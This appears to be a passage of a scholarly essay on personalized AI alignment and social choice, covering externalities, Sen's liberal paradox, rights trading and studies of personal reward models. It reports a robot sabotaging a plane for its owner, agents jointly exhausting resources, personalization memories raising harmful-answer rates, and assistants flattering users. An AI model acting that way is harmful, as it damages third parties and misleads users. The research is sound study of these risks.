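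If the two people could pay each other, the target could pay the user 5 to drop the idea, leaving the user with 5 instead of 3 and the target with −5 instead of −10. The externality is Pareto-relevant by Buchanan and Stubblebine's test, and this deal would fix it. Most people would call the deal blackmail. Whether it is acceptable depends on who had the right to decide, which we can't determine from efficiency alone.

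The target's loss of 10 doesn't appear in any reward model. If the target has a personal model, it scores only what the target's own assistant does, and a target who has never used AI has no model. Collecting more feedback from users won't change this, because nobody asks the target about the effects of someone else's assistant.

Pooling annotators' preferences gave third parties some protection against humiliating fake images, more or less by accident. Annotators who rate answers to other people's requests judge them partly as bystanders, and most bystanders dislike such images. If 999 annotators out of 1,000 prefer a refusal, the pooled reward model scores the refusal ln 999, or about 6.9, above the image. A personal reward model for the one remaining person scores the image higher. Personalization removes the other 999 people from the decision, which is appropriate for choosing how terse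 answers should be but not for deciding whether to make humiliating fakes of someone else.

### Decisions that nobody can split

In both examples, each user's assistant had a separate choice to make, but some decisions can't be divided this way. A hospital with one kidney can give it to only one patient, even when people disagree about who should get it.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that even after a developer has learned each person's preferences separately, a decision affecting several people still requires some way of combining those preferences. They describe each person by a set of weights on an option's features, as in the earlier example of brevity and caution, and measure how well a decision rule serves a person compared with tossing a coin.

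Suppose that patient P would gain 10 more years of life from the kidney than patient Q, but that Q has waited 5 years longer. Person 1 gives both considerations a weight of 1, so P scores higher by 10 − 5 = 5. Person 2 gives waiting time a weight of 3 instead, so Q scores higher by 15 − 10 = 5. If the system gives the kidney to P with probability p, person 1's welfare relative to a coin toss is 5(p − 0.5) and person 2's is −5(p − 0.5), which always add up to zero. With perfect knowledge of both people, we would know exactly how much they disagree, but we would still need some other basis for choosing p.

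One option is a lottery over personal models, which draws a person at random and decides as that person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences to such a lottery, but also that it can do very badly when a small group cares a great deal and the majority hardly cares at all. Suppose nine people would gain 1 from some decision and a tenth person would lose 100. The lottery makes that decision nine times out of ten, so a coin toss would be better. Under their assumptions, an ordinary pooled reward model is also like a lottery, with the same effects on average as sampling an annotator for each question and copying the answer. Even with separate models, we therefore still have to choose an aggregation method, and the models are only one possible input to it.

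The paper's data suggest that the problem is real but more serious in some domains than in others. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from their choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, chatbot answers and whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on which considerations counted in favor of an option and differed over how much, so a compromise required them to give up relatively little. On chatbot answers and car crashes, they often disagreed about whether a consideration counted for or against an option. Personal models could resolve much of the disagreement about chatbot answers, because different users can receive different answers. They can't do this for crashes, because a car that follows its owner's preferences about whom to spare also applies them to pedestrians.

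### Direct and social alignment

The standard terms for this reply come from Korinek and Balwit. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the externalities it imposes on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though they accept that these could be different parties, as when a company runs a model and a user directs it. A perfect personal reward model achieves direct alignment with the user, so the two flooding assistants are directly aligned but socially misaligned.

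Whether the same system with the same effects fails at direct or social alignment depends on what its operator wants. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarization. If Mark is dismayed by this, the system has failed at direct alignment, because it pursued too narrow a version of his goals. If he finds out and carries on, it has failed at social alignment.

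The two problems would therefore coincide if the operator cared enough about other people. Suppose each user cares about the other person's payoff w times as much as their own. Flooding raises the user's payoff by 1 and lowers the other applicant's by 2, so the user floods only if 1 is greater than 2w, or w is below 0.5. The fake image raises the user's payoff by 3 and lowers the other person's by 10, so the user asks for it only if w is below 0.3. Personalization would then protect third parties only as far as the user cares about them. Korinek and Balwit add that even a perfect altruist has to know what other people want. An altruist who is mistaken about this, and whom no democratic process can correct, becomes a well-meaning dictator.

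The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a story in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot's owner has a dinner and a meeting with a secretary-general on the same evening. The robot resolves the conflict by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell argues that if the owner had cared about the other people involved, a robot that satisfied the owner's preferences would never have done this. If the owner is indifferent to others, the robot has no reason to avoid delaying planes or stealing money from strangers' bank accounts.

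Russell's robot does obvious damage by itself, but in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch is more worried about damage that no single system causes. In one of his stories, companies hand their management over to AI systems one after another, because they would otherwise lose to competitors that had already done so. The systems trade with each other and production soars, until together they are using up farmland, drinking water and other things humans need to survive. This is the job applicants' problem on a much larger scale. A system truly loyal to its owners might warn them well before the water ran out, but A and B could both read the payoff table and would still flood unless each had some assurance that the other would stop.

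*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion on ethical grounds. It argues that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and that developers should design them with non-users in mind as well. It also argues that the limits on an assistant's behavior should come from principles that a society settles by fair deliberation, including its laws and norms. The paper points out that developers mostly test models one at a time. That is a weakness here, because a test of A's assistant working for A would find nothing wrong.

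*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also favors many different AI systems serving different ends, but rejects the idea that any of them should simply satisfy preferences. It argues that each system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. On this view, a person targeted by fake images would have a say in what assistants may do, even if that person wasn't a customer.

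These proposals need some account of what society wants, so they again face the difficulty of aggregating preferences. Korinek and Balwit accept that Arrow's theorem generally rules out a complete social ranking, and they ask AI systems to respect only the comparisons on which people broadly agree, such as that saving lives is good. This makes social alignment more achievable. Requiring complete unanimity would be too strict, because the user who wants the fake image could veto any rule against it, even if everyone else supported the rule. Korinek and Balwit therefore allow for near-universal agreement, but someone must still decide how much agreement is enough.

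### People already act for themselves

The strongest objection to these concerns is that the conflict isn't new. People have always pursued their own interests in ways that do others some harm, with help from secretaries, lawyers and word processors, and nobody expects a word processor to protect the people its user writes about. Societies handle the serious conflicts through laws against harms such as fraud, libel and harassment, and deliberately leave much other harm alone. If those laws are adequate, an assistant only has to be loyal to its user and keep its user within the law.

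Korinek and Balwit provide a lot of support for this answer. They point out that the laws and customs that already bind people and companies apply by extension to the AI systems they operate. A civilian may not kill someone, so a civilian may not program a robot to do it. They also note that competing companies harm each other all the time, and that society accepts this as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law.

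Courts and tribunals can sometimes apply existing legal principles to AI systems without much difficulty. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted fare in November 2022. The airline argued that it was not bound by the offer, but a tribunal ruled in February 2024 that it was.

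The answer is right that personal models didn't create the conflict between someone who makes a cruel image and its target, and that an AI developer need not be the one to settle it. But it is incompatible with the claim that separate models remove the need to combine people's preferences. A law against such images is a collective decision that the target's loss matters more than the user's gain. If personal models are acceptable only because laws prohibit such uses, then legislatures are still combining people's preferences. The answer therefore supports only the weaker claim that AI creates no new work for legislatures.

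### What cheap, capable delegation changes

That claim is less convincing because effort holds people back as well as law, and AI removes much of that effort. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When watching someone took many hours of human work, governments watched only important targets, and a law against watching everyone would have been redundant. Once AI systems could do much of that work, societies needed legal limits they had never had to write before.

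The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose that flooding employers without an assistant takes effort worth 1.5. A would get 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by flooding alone, which is less than the 3 that A gets if both hold back. If B floods, A would get 0.5 by flooding too and 1 by holding back. Both applicants therefore hold back and get 3 each. If assistants reduce that effort to nearly zero, the original table applies again and both flood, even though neither the law nor anyone's preferences have changed. The effort of writing applications had prevented flooding, as a rule might have, and nobody had noticed because nobody had needed to write such a rule.

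Delegating a task also used to mean asking another person, who could refuse. Someone who wanted a convincing fake image had to learn to make it or find a person willing to make it for them. Many of the people they asked would have given some weight to the harm to the target, even if the customer didn't care about it. An assistant trained only to please its user would make the image without weighing that harm. This may matter even more for organizations. Korinek and Balwit observe that social norms affect companies and governments only through the people who work for them. If AI systems replace those workers, the norms will have fewer people to act through.

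Personalized assistants also increase the number of people one user can affect. Marciano describes Buchanan's 1965 argument that people tend to follow moral rules in small groups, where they expect their conduct to influence how others behave, and to do whatever is convenient in large ones, where it makes no visible difference. Buchanan was optimistic about private cooperation but thought that externalities would remain a problem in large groups. A user whose assistant can write to ten thousand strangers in an afternoon is dealing with a very large group. Someone who would never lie to a neighbor might not think much about each stranger who receives an exaggerated appeal.

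The law also has gaps. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an AI agent shouldn't do anything that would be illegal for its user, but they warn that the law will sometimes be ambiguous or not cover a case. Flooding employers with truthful applications is plausibly one such case, since each application is proper and the harm comes from their number. Even where the law is clear, someone has to detect the offense. Russell expects that a capable machine serving an unscrupulous owner would learn to break rules without getting caught, so rules would probably fail to contain it.

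Korinek and Balwit are more hopeful than Russell about rules that apply to AI systems directly. It was hard to establish whether individual loan officers were biased when they decided who got credit, and an algorithm that makes the same decisions is easier to check. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Russell is describing a machine that cares only about its owner and treats every rule as an obstacle, while Korinek and Balwit want developers to build the norms into the system so that it has less reason to look for a way around them. A model trained only on its user's preferences would be closer to Russell's machine.

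## Wishes about other people's private choices

Flooding employers with applications takes interviews away from a rival applicant, and a humiliating fake image damages its target's reputation. But people also care about things that don't directly affect them. A vegetarian may wish that nobody's assistant suggested recipes for veal, and a believer may wish that nobody's assistant made jokes about God. These are nosy preferences, meaning preferences about other people's private choices. They violate premise 3 even when no user does anything to anyone else, and they are the subject of a famous theorem in welfare economics.

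### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagined two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel known for its sex scenes. Prude disapproves of the book and Lewd wants to read it. They rank the three possible outcomes like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
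| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort more.

Suppose a liberal society lets people decide what they themselves read. Lewd chooses "Lewd reads it" over "nobody reads it", and Prude chooses "nobody reads it" over "Prude reads it". Respecting both choices puts "Lewd reads it" first, "nobody reads it" second and "Prude reads it" last. But both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so respecting that shared preference puts the last outcome above the first and makes the ranking circular, like the majority vote among A, B and C.

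Sen proved that no method of aggregation can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
- At least two people each have the last word over at least one pair of outcomes.
- It never produces a circle.

In the book example, the two protected choices overlap because both include "nobody reads it", but the proof doesn't depend on this. Suppose one person decides between a and b, and another decides between c and d. From best to worst, the first person ranks the outcomes d, a, b, c, and the second ranks them b, c, d, a. Then a beats b because the first person prefers it, b beats c because both do, c beats d because the second person does, and d beats a because both do.

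Sen's theorem assumes less than Arrow's. It doesn't require a complete ranking, and it allows the ranking of two outcomes to depend on other outcomes. Its conclusion is also harder to avoid. Numerical strengths of preference broke the circle among A, B and C, but Sen (1999) argued in his Nobel lecture that comparing strengths across people can't settle this conflict satisfactorily. Lewd's claim to decide what Lewd reads is based on the choice being Lewd's own business, so it would be just as good if Prude cared more about the choice than Lewd did.

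### Two assistants, one prude

In *A Model for the Capability Approach*, Parikh (2025) points out a complication in the book example. There is only one copy, so if one person reads it, the other can't. The problem remains with personal models, even though they remove that shortage.

Suppose two users, Peter and Lucy, each set whether their own assistant may write explicit material. Peter is prudish. He gets 1 if his own assistant is clean and 2 if Lucy's is. Lucy gets 1 if her own assistant is explicit and 2 if Peter's is, since she likes the thought of him blushing. With Peter's payoff first:

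| | Lucy's is clean | Lucy's is explicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Peter's is clean** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Peter's is explicit** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Peter, the prude, gains 1 by keeping his own assistant clean, and Lucy gains 1 by making hers explicit, regardless of what the other does. If both choose freely, each therefore ends up with a payoff of 1. If they swapped settings, so that Peter had the explicit assistant and Lucy the clean one, each would get 2.

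This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the job applicants' table, with "keeps the setting they like" in place of "floods" and every payoff lower by 1. *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2019) credits the economist Ben Fine with spotting this connection in 1975. But the job applicants lose interviews, while Peter's only loss is that his wish about what happens on Lucy's screen goes unmet.

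Giving everyone their own model is a rule for social choice, not an alternative to it, because it lets each person decide one part of the world. Gârbacea argued against pooled models on the grounds that personal ones would be a Pareto improvement, but for Peter and Lucy, personal models are Pareto inefficient. They would do better on average with one shared setting chosen by a coin toss, which would give each of them an even chance of 3 or 0, for an average of 1.5.

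Giving each user control over their own assistant is only one way to allocate rights. Parents might instead control a child's assistant, or an employer the assistants that its staff use at work. A developer gives users a right when it lets them change a setting, and otherwise keeps that right for itself. User control is often the best allocation, but justifying it takes an argument about who should control what, and the fact that the models are separate is not such an argument.

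### Why the theorem doesn't favor narrow models

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra relies partly on Sen's theorem to argue for narrowly aligned models. But the theorem applies to outcomes, and an outcome can be a list of what many models do. Peter and Lucy each have their own model, which is as narrow as alignment can get, and the ranking of outcomes is still circular. Both prefer the swap to free choice. Under Lucy's right, free choice ranks above both assistants being clean, and under Peter's right, both being clean ranks above the swap.

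The theorem arguably fits separate models better than a shared one. Sen wanted to protect a person's choice between outcomes that differ only in something private to that person. If everyone uses the same model, changing its answer changes what everybody receives, so it is hard to find two outcomes that differ only in one user's private business. With separate models, two outcomes can differ only in whether Lucy's assistant is explicit, which makes that a natural candidate for a protected choice.

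Mishra's illustration also doesn't produce the conflict. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party: it is fascist, it is not fascist, or it is too complicated to classify. One ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". The other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra reasons that liberal values put "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". Together, these preferences give a consistent ranking, the same as the second annotator's. It also matches the only preference the annotators share, which is for "complicated" over "fascist". The ranking would be circular if both annotators preferred "fascist" to "not fascist", but only the first does. The problem with this example doesn't make Sen's theorem false.

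### Trading the right away

If Peter and Lucy would both gain by swapping, the obvious remedy is to let them, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974. *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2009) quotes him as saying that a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit". On this view, the circle arises because Sen assumed people must exercise their rights even when they would rather not. If Peter gives up his right to a clean assistant and Lucy gives up hers to an explicit one in return, "both clean" no longer ranks above the swap, so the circle disappears and each gets 2.

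Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends this solution against several objections from Sen, including that the contract would be hard to enforce because Lewd can't make sure that Prude reads the book. Chang replies that this is a practical difficulty and doesn't make the trade undesirable. Peter is also tempted to cheat, since he gets 3 instead of 2 if he secretly switches his assistant back to clean while Lucy keeps hers clean. The agreement may be easier to enforce with assistants than with readers, because a provider could link the two settings so that neither changes without the other, though nobody can force Peter to read what his assistant writes.

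Without a provider's help, the arrangement might still hold if Peter and Lucy deal with each other repeatedly. Saari and Petron suggest tit-for-tat, in which each person cooperates as long as the other did so last time. In a harsher version, one breach ends the deal for good. Peter then gains 1 on the day he cheats and loses 1 on every later day, because he gets 1 instead of 2. Cheating doesn't leave him better off if he values each day at least half as much as the day before. But each of them has to be able to check the other's setting, so enforcing the deal would make their private choices less private.

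Sen also objected that in Gibbard's system the nosy preference always beats the personal one. Chang answers that it does so only when the same person holds both and ranks the nosy one higher. Peter would rather have Lucy's assistant clean than his own, and it would be odd for a liberal to overrule him in the name of his freedom. If Lucy refuses the swap because she believes people should mind their own business, then in Chang's view she doesn't prefer it, so there is no unanimous wish to override. Sen would say that she might still be happier with the swap. They disagree partly about whether "better off" means being happier or getting what one would choose. Sen later accepted that people should generally be free to make such contracts, but doubted that people who value minding their own business would want to.

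The trade looks less innocent when one side has more power. McQuillin and Sugden adapt an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which a mine owner will hire a worker only if the worker attends a particular church. If the worker can sign away his freedom of worship, taking the job means giving his employer some control over his worship. If the right is inalienable, he can take the job and still decide each week whether to go. In both cases he starts with control over his own worship and nobody can make him take the job, so a list of what each person can bring about wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

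An employer could make the same kind of offer about the assistant a worker uses at home. Peter and Lucy have equal bargaining power, and both benefit from their deal. A worker in a town with one employer has less bargaining power but might also prefer the job with the condition to no job, and Gibbard's principle would permit that deal. The rule "everyone gets their own model" therefore needs to specify whether users can sign away control, and to whom.

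### Discounting the wish or limiting the right

Instead of letting people trade, we could give less weight to their nosy preferences. The mathematician Julian Blau showed in 1975 that Sen's conflict can arise only when people have meddlesome preferences about each other's private choices. If we remove those preferences from the example, Peter gets 1 if his own assistant is clean and Lucy gets 1 if hers is explicit. Each of them then gets 1 from free choice and 0 from the swap, so Premise 3 holds again and personal models are best for everyone.

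We could discount nosy preferences instead of removing them completely. If they count at a fraction k of their strength, the swap is worth 2k to each user and free choice is still worth 1, so free choice is better whenever k is below one half. But a partial discount can fail when many people object. Suppose 1,000 other users each mind Lucy's setting by 0.01 and we add up everyone's preferences. Their objections total 10, or 5 at half weight, while Lucy gains 1. To protect her against any number of objectors, we would have to give their objections no weight.

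Discounting protects Peter and Lucy's freedom, but it also has the awkward result of ignoring how they would both use it. They both want the swap, and nobody else needs to be involved, yet the discounted numbers rank it below free choice.

Saari and Petron consider restricting people's rights instead of their preferences. They say that a person's choice imposes a "strong negative externality" when someone else ranks the rejected outcome above the chosen one, with at least one other outcome in between. They prove that every circle of Sen's kind imposes at least one such externality on every person, and that no circle can arise if people may decide only when their choice imposes none. They compare this restriction to noise laws that officials enforce only when someone complains.

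Under this rule, users control their own assistants only if nobody else minds too much, and in the example both users lose that control. Lucy has the right to decide between free choice and both assistants being clean, and she picks free choice. Peter ranks "both clean" first, the swap second and free choice third, so her decision imposes a strong externality on him. Peter has the right to decide between "both clean" and the swap, and he picks "both clean". His decision imposes a strong externality on Lucy, because she ranks free choice between those two options.

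It makes sense to let neighbors' complaints limit loud music because it enters their houses, but Lucy's private conversations don't enter Peter's. Letting strong disapproval cancel her right would give the most control to whoever is most offended. Counting the outcomes in between is also a rough measure of offense, because adding another possible outcome to the list could turn a mild externality into a strong one without changing how anyone feels about the original outcomes.

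### Rights as permitted moves

All of these repairs treat Lucy's right as something society must include in a ranking of outcomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that this is a mistake, because rights are constraints on what society may choose. Lucy and Peter each set their own assistant, which fixes some features of the world, and society may then rank the outcomes that are still possible. In the example, only one outcome remains, so there is nothing to rank and no circle arises.

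Nozick's remark led to more formal accounts of rights based on game theory, which Suzumura describes as one of the main lines of response to Sen. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with our ordinary idea of a right. For example, Ann and Bob each own a white shirt and a blue one, and Ann wants to match Bob. She guesses that he will wear blue and puts on her blue shirt, but he wears white. Ann would have preferred both to wear white, and that outcome differs from the actual one only in her own shirt. By Sen's definition, the actual outcome violates her right to choose her shirt, even though nobody stopped her from wearing white.

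This false alarm disappears if we describe rights as permitted moves. Ann has her right as long as she may pick either shirt, whatever Bob wears and however she feels about the result. This description suits software well because a settings page is a list of permitted moves, and a provider can write one without knowing anyone's preferences.

A different definition of rights removes the contradiction from the social ranking, but Peter and Lucy still end up with 1 each when they could have had 2, so the outcome isn't Pareto efficient. Saari and Petron quote Gaertner and colleagues as accepting that the problem "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights". Sen makes a related distinction between the process aspect of liberty, which is being in charge of one's own choices, and its opportunity aspect, which is being able to achieve what one would choose in one's private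 life. He grants that his theorem concentrated on opportunity and that process matters too, but thinks that attending only to process is just as narrow.

Somebody also has to write the list of moves, and in 1992 Sen pressed the question of how a society decides which ones to permit. A settings page that lets Lucy choose explicit material and a page that doesn't are both clear allocations of rights. To choose between them, we have to consider what people would do with each and who would mind, so deciding what to put on the list depends on the same preferences that the list leaves out.

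### Counting disapproval only when everyone agrees

Chang combines several of these ideas. When everyone prefers one outcome to another, he would count even their nosy preferences. When preferences conflict, he would leave out the nosy ones, because counting them would mean asking one person to give something up for the sake of another person's opinion about their life. So Peter and Lucy may swap, but Peter can't force a clean assistant on Lucy.

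If we apply this to one pair of outcomes at a time, the ranking becomes circular again. The swap ranks above free choice because both users prefer it. Free choice ranks above "both clean" because the users disagree and these outcomes differ only in Lucy's assistant, so her own wish decides. "Both clean" ranks above the swap because the users disagree and these outcomes differ only in Peter's assistant, so his own wish decides.

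Chang's solution is that a right no longer determines the ranking once its holder wants to waive it. Peter would give up his right to a clean assistant to move from free choice to the swap, so that right can't be used to rank "both clean" above the swap. But this makes the ranking of those two outcomes depend on how he feels about a third, which Arrow's last condition forbids. Chang accepts that his theory breaks some of the usual conditions of social choice theory, and argues that they are too strict because they rule out rights that people can waive.

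The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object that under such a theory a trivial change in the facts can change the whole basis of the decision. Suppose an explicit assistant for Peter is worth 1.01 to Lucy instead of 2. Both still prefer the swap, and the value of 2 that Peter places on Lucy having a clean assistant counts in full. If it is worth 0.99 to her, the swap would leave her 0.01 worse off, so they no longer agree and Peter's 2 counts for nothing.

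Chang replies that the two cases differ in kind, however close the numbers are. At 1.01 nobody loses, but at 0.99 Lucy would lose something to satisfy Peter's feelings about her private life. This is a good answer for a contract between two people, but it helps less with rules for millions of users, because almost any change will leave somebody at least 0.01 worse off. Somebody will also disapprove of the change itself. If we count a third user's opinion that Peter and Lucy shouldn't swap, the swap isn't unanimously preferred. Chang agrees, but points out that the third user can't stop the swap without a legal right to do so. In a large population, then, Lucy's protection comes mostly from how rights are allocated, and agreement matters only among the people who hold them.

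### Whether disapproval counts

In *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded*, Bierbrauer compares Sen's prude with a fishery downstream from a chemical plant. The plant's pollution kills fish, and the fishery could pay the plant to pollute less. By the same reasoning, the prude could pay someone not to read a book he disapproves of. Bierbrauer asks whether the two cases deserve the same treatment.

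Buchanan and Stubblebine's definition of an externality does not distinguish hurt feelings from dead fish. Lucy's setting affects Peter's utility, so it meets the definition. It also passes their test for a Pareto-relevant externality. If Lucy switches from her free choice to a clean assistant, Peter gains 2 and she loses 1. If he pays her 1.5 to switch, each ends up with 1.5 instead of 1.

If disapproval counts as an externality, almost no use of AI is private. With hundreds of millions of users, somebody will object to almost any joke, diet, prayer or romance that an assistant helps with. Everyone's model would then affect everyone else, and premise 3 would fail even for the conversations that seemed safest. Hiding the conversations wouldn't fully solve this, because even if Peter never learns what Lucy's assistant writes and may feel less distress as a result, he still wants it to be clean.

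If disapproval doesn't count, premise 3 becomes much more plausible, but giving everyone their favorite model is then best for everyone only by a measure that ignores some of their preferences. Bierbrauer notes that a liberal prude would agree to leave his disapproval out. He would admit that Lucy's reading annoys him but wouldn't want his annoyance to justify interfering. An illiberal prude wouldn't agree, so leaving out his preference overrules him.

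Leaving out disapproval also requires deciding what counts as private. Bierbrauer considers this clear enough from context and doesn't define it formally. Parikh shows how easily the boundary moves. Sen's favorite example of a purely private choice was whether to sleep on one's back or belly, but a wife whose husband snores on his back has a reason to care. Assistants raise harder cases. Suppose Lucy has hers write an explicit story about Peter and never shows it to anyone. She can say that the assistant is hers and the reading is private, while Peter can say that the story is about him and that this time his objection isn't nosy. Both have perfectly accurate personal models, but those models can't determine which of them should decide.

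## Evidence on the size of the effects

Lucy's story about Peter is a borderline case. If most of what people ask of AI systems is clearly private, personal models would remove most of the conflict between users, and societies could deal with the rest separately. Personal models would resolve much less if most requests affect other people.

Usage figures give mixed evidence on how often AI use affects third parties. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use language models, most often for help with writing, and most writing has a reader. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI system for relationship advice, which always involves somebody else. But most of the 50 randomly sampled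 conversations with language models examined in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) concerned recommendations such as recipes or cities to visit, emotional matters, or general questions about politics and morals.

None of these figures measures how often an answer leaves a third party worse off. Estimating this requires experiments, and most of the existing ones test assistants that side with their user rather than models fitted to one user.

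### What users disagree about

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed answers from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Respondents described in a few sentences how an AI language model should always behave. The researchers sorted the answers into values and recorded whether each respondent wanted a value, rejected it or had mixed feelings. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the answers, and no other value reached a quarter. Here are some of the other counts, together with the people each wish mainly concerns (which was not part of the coding):

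| Wish | For | Mixed | Against | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 | the user |
| answers that are easy to understand | 291 | 0 | 1 | the user |
| adapting to the user or situation | 183 | 3 | 17 | the user |
| a human-like manner | 131 | 22 | 76 | the user |
| keeping people from danger | 319 | 10 | 0 | the user and others |
| fairness, no discrimination | 173 | 4 | 0 | mostly others |
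| guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 | the user and others |

Respondents split most over human-likeness and guardrails. Of the 229 who mentioned a human-like manner, 57 percent wanted it and 33 percent rejected it, some because they found it creepy. Separate models could settle nearly all of this, because one user's chatty assistant doesn't stop another user from having a dry one. (A few respondents worried that such assistants would replace human relationships, which having a dry one themselves wouldn't prevent.)

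Disagreements about guardrails, the rules that make a model refuse or give warnings, are harder to resolve with personal models. Of the 162 respondents who mentioned guardrails, 65 percent were in favor and 23 percent against. Some complaints were about private use. For instance, filters had flagged people's own fiction, and one user wanted to judge for themselves what was offensive. Personal models could accommodate these people while keeping guardrails for those who want them for their own use. But one respondent wrote "Don't help terrorists", and giving that respondent a stricter assistant would not change what a terrorist's assistant does.

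Respondents hardly disagreed about keeping people safe or about fairness. This suggests users might agree on some limits more easily than the impossibility theorems imply. However, these were short answers to an open question, and the nearly four-fifths of respondents who didn't mention danger may have taken safety for granted or may not have cared. Two people who coded the same sample of answers also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

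The survey can't be used to estimate how common nosy preferences are, because its question was about "an AI language model" and didn't specify whose. A respondent who asked for politeness may have been thinking of their own assistant or of everybody's.

Although 729 respondents wanted truthfulness and none objected, the wish is harder to satisfy than it looks because they meant different things by it. Some meant the consensus of experts, some meant hearing all sides, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought AI systems were leaving out. In one of the 50 conversations, a user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. A personal reward model fitted to that user's choices would learn to avoid those answers, and anyone the user went on to infect would share the harm.

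### What fitting a model to one user does to it

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested personal reward models directly. They compared eight methods, mostly built on a small language model from 2023, on three sets of comparisons:

- P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. At least one of them disagreed with the others on every pair of answers.
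- Reddit TL;DR has five real annotators who compared summaries of online posts. They disagreed on 49 percent of the pairs.
- Personal-LLM has eight simulated users, each based on an existing reward model. They disagreed on 87 percent of the pairs, but on most of these only one or two users dissented.

The best method learned an embedding for each user while training on all users' comparisons. It beat a separate reward model for each user by up to 6 percent. This result supports using other users' data, but it doesn't measure the gain over a pooled model.

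The benefit of personalization over pooling depended on how much users disagreed. On the real summaries, where the majority's choice matched each annotator's at least 81 percent of the time, almost all the methods did about equally well. In Personal-LLM, one simulated user agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time. The pooled model served this user badly but a separate model served them well, which supports Gârbacea's claim about minority tastes. The method with the best average accuracy only partly succeeded with this user.

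Dong and colleagues then took a reward model that did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' comparisons. Its scores on standard tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 percent with the two simulated datasets but barely changed with the real summaries.

The simulated users in P-SOUPS differed only in how they wanted things explained, so premise 3 was practically true of them, and none of them had asked for unsafe answers. Fitting a model to their tastes still weakened its safeguards, presumably because the narrow training overwrote some of what it had learned earlier. Premise 3 concerns what people want, so it can't rule out spillovers that nobody wants. This kind of damage may be easier to prevent than harm from a real conflict of interests, because no user would have to give anything up.

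Some assistants personalize by storing memories of the user, without changing the model. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested five memory systems with five language models. They gave the assistants harmless memories of a user's hobbies, work and plans, then made requests that a safe assistant should refuse. In every combination, harmful answers were more common than with the same model without memories. The smallest relative increase was 15.8 percent, from 23.1 to 26.8 percent of requests, and the largest was 243.7 percent, from 9.0 to 30.9 percent of requests.

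The increase occurred mainly when the memories and the request were about the same subject. Guo and colleagues conclude that a harmless background makes a harmful request look justified. They also found that a simple check for this mistake made it less common. Some of the requests would have endangered only the user, so the figures overstate the risk to third parties.

### Memory and flattery

AI systems tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. This matters to third parties who are in a dispute with the user.

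Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the effect of information about the user on inappropriate agreement. They generated 3,298 messages designed to draw undeserved agreement and gave them to 14 models, preceded by different kinds of text. A profile that matched the user, placed just before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. So part of the effect comes from personal talk in general rather than knowledge of the particular user, though the users were all synthetic.

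Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Agreement rose most when models had a stored profile of the user, for example by 45 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) finds more sycophancy with memory systems than with models that simply receive the earlier conversation. The step that extracts memories from the conversation accounts for a substantial part of it.

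All three studies personalize through the text a model receives. A personal reward model could have a larger effect if people reward flattery when they compare answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this in three large collections of human comparisons. For each collection they took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

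| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | paid workers acting as the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
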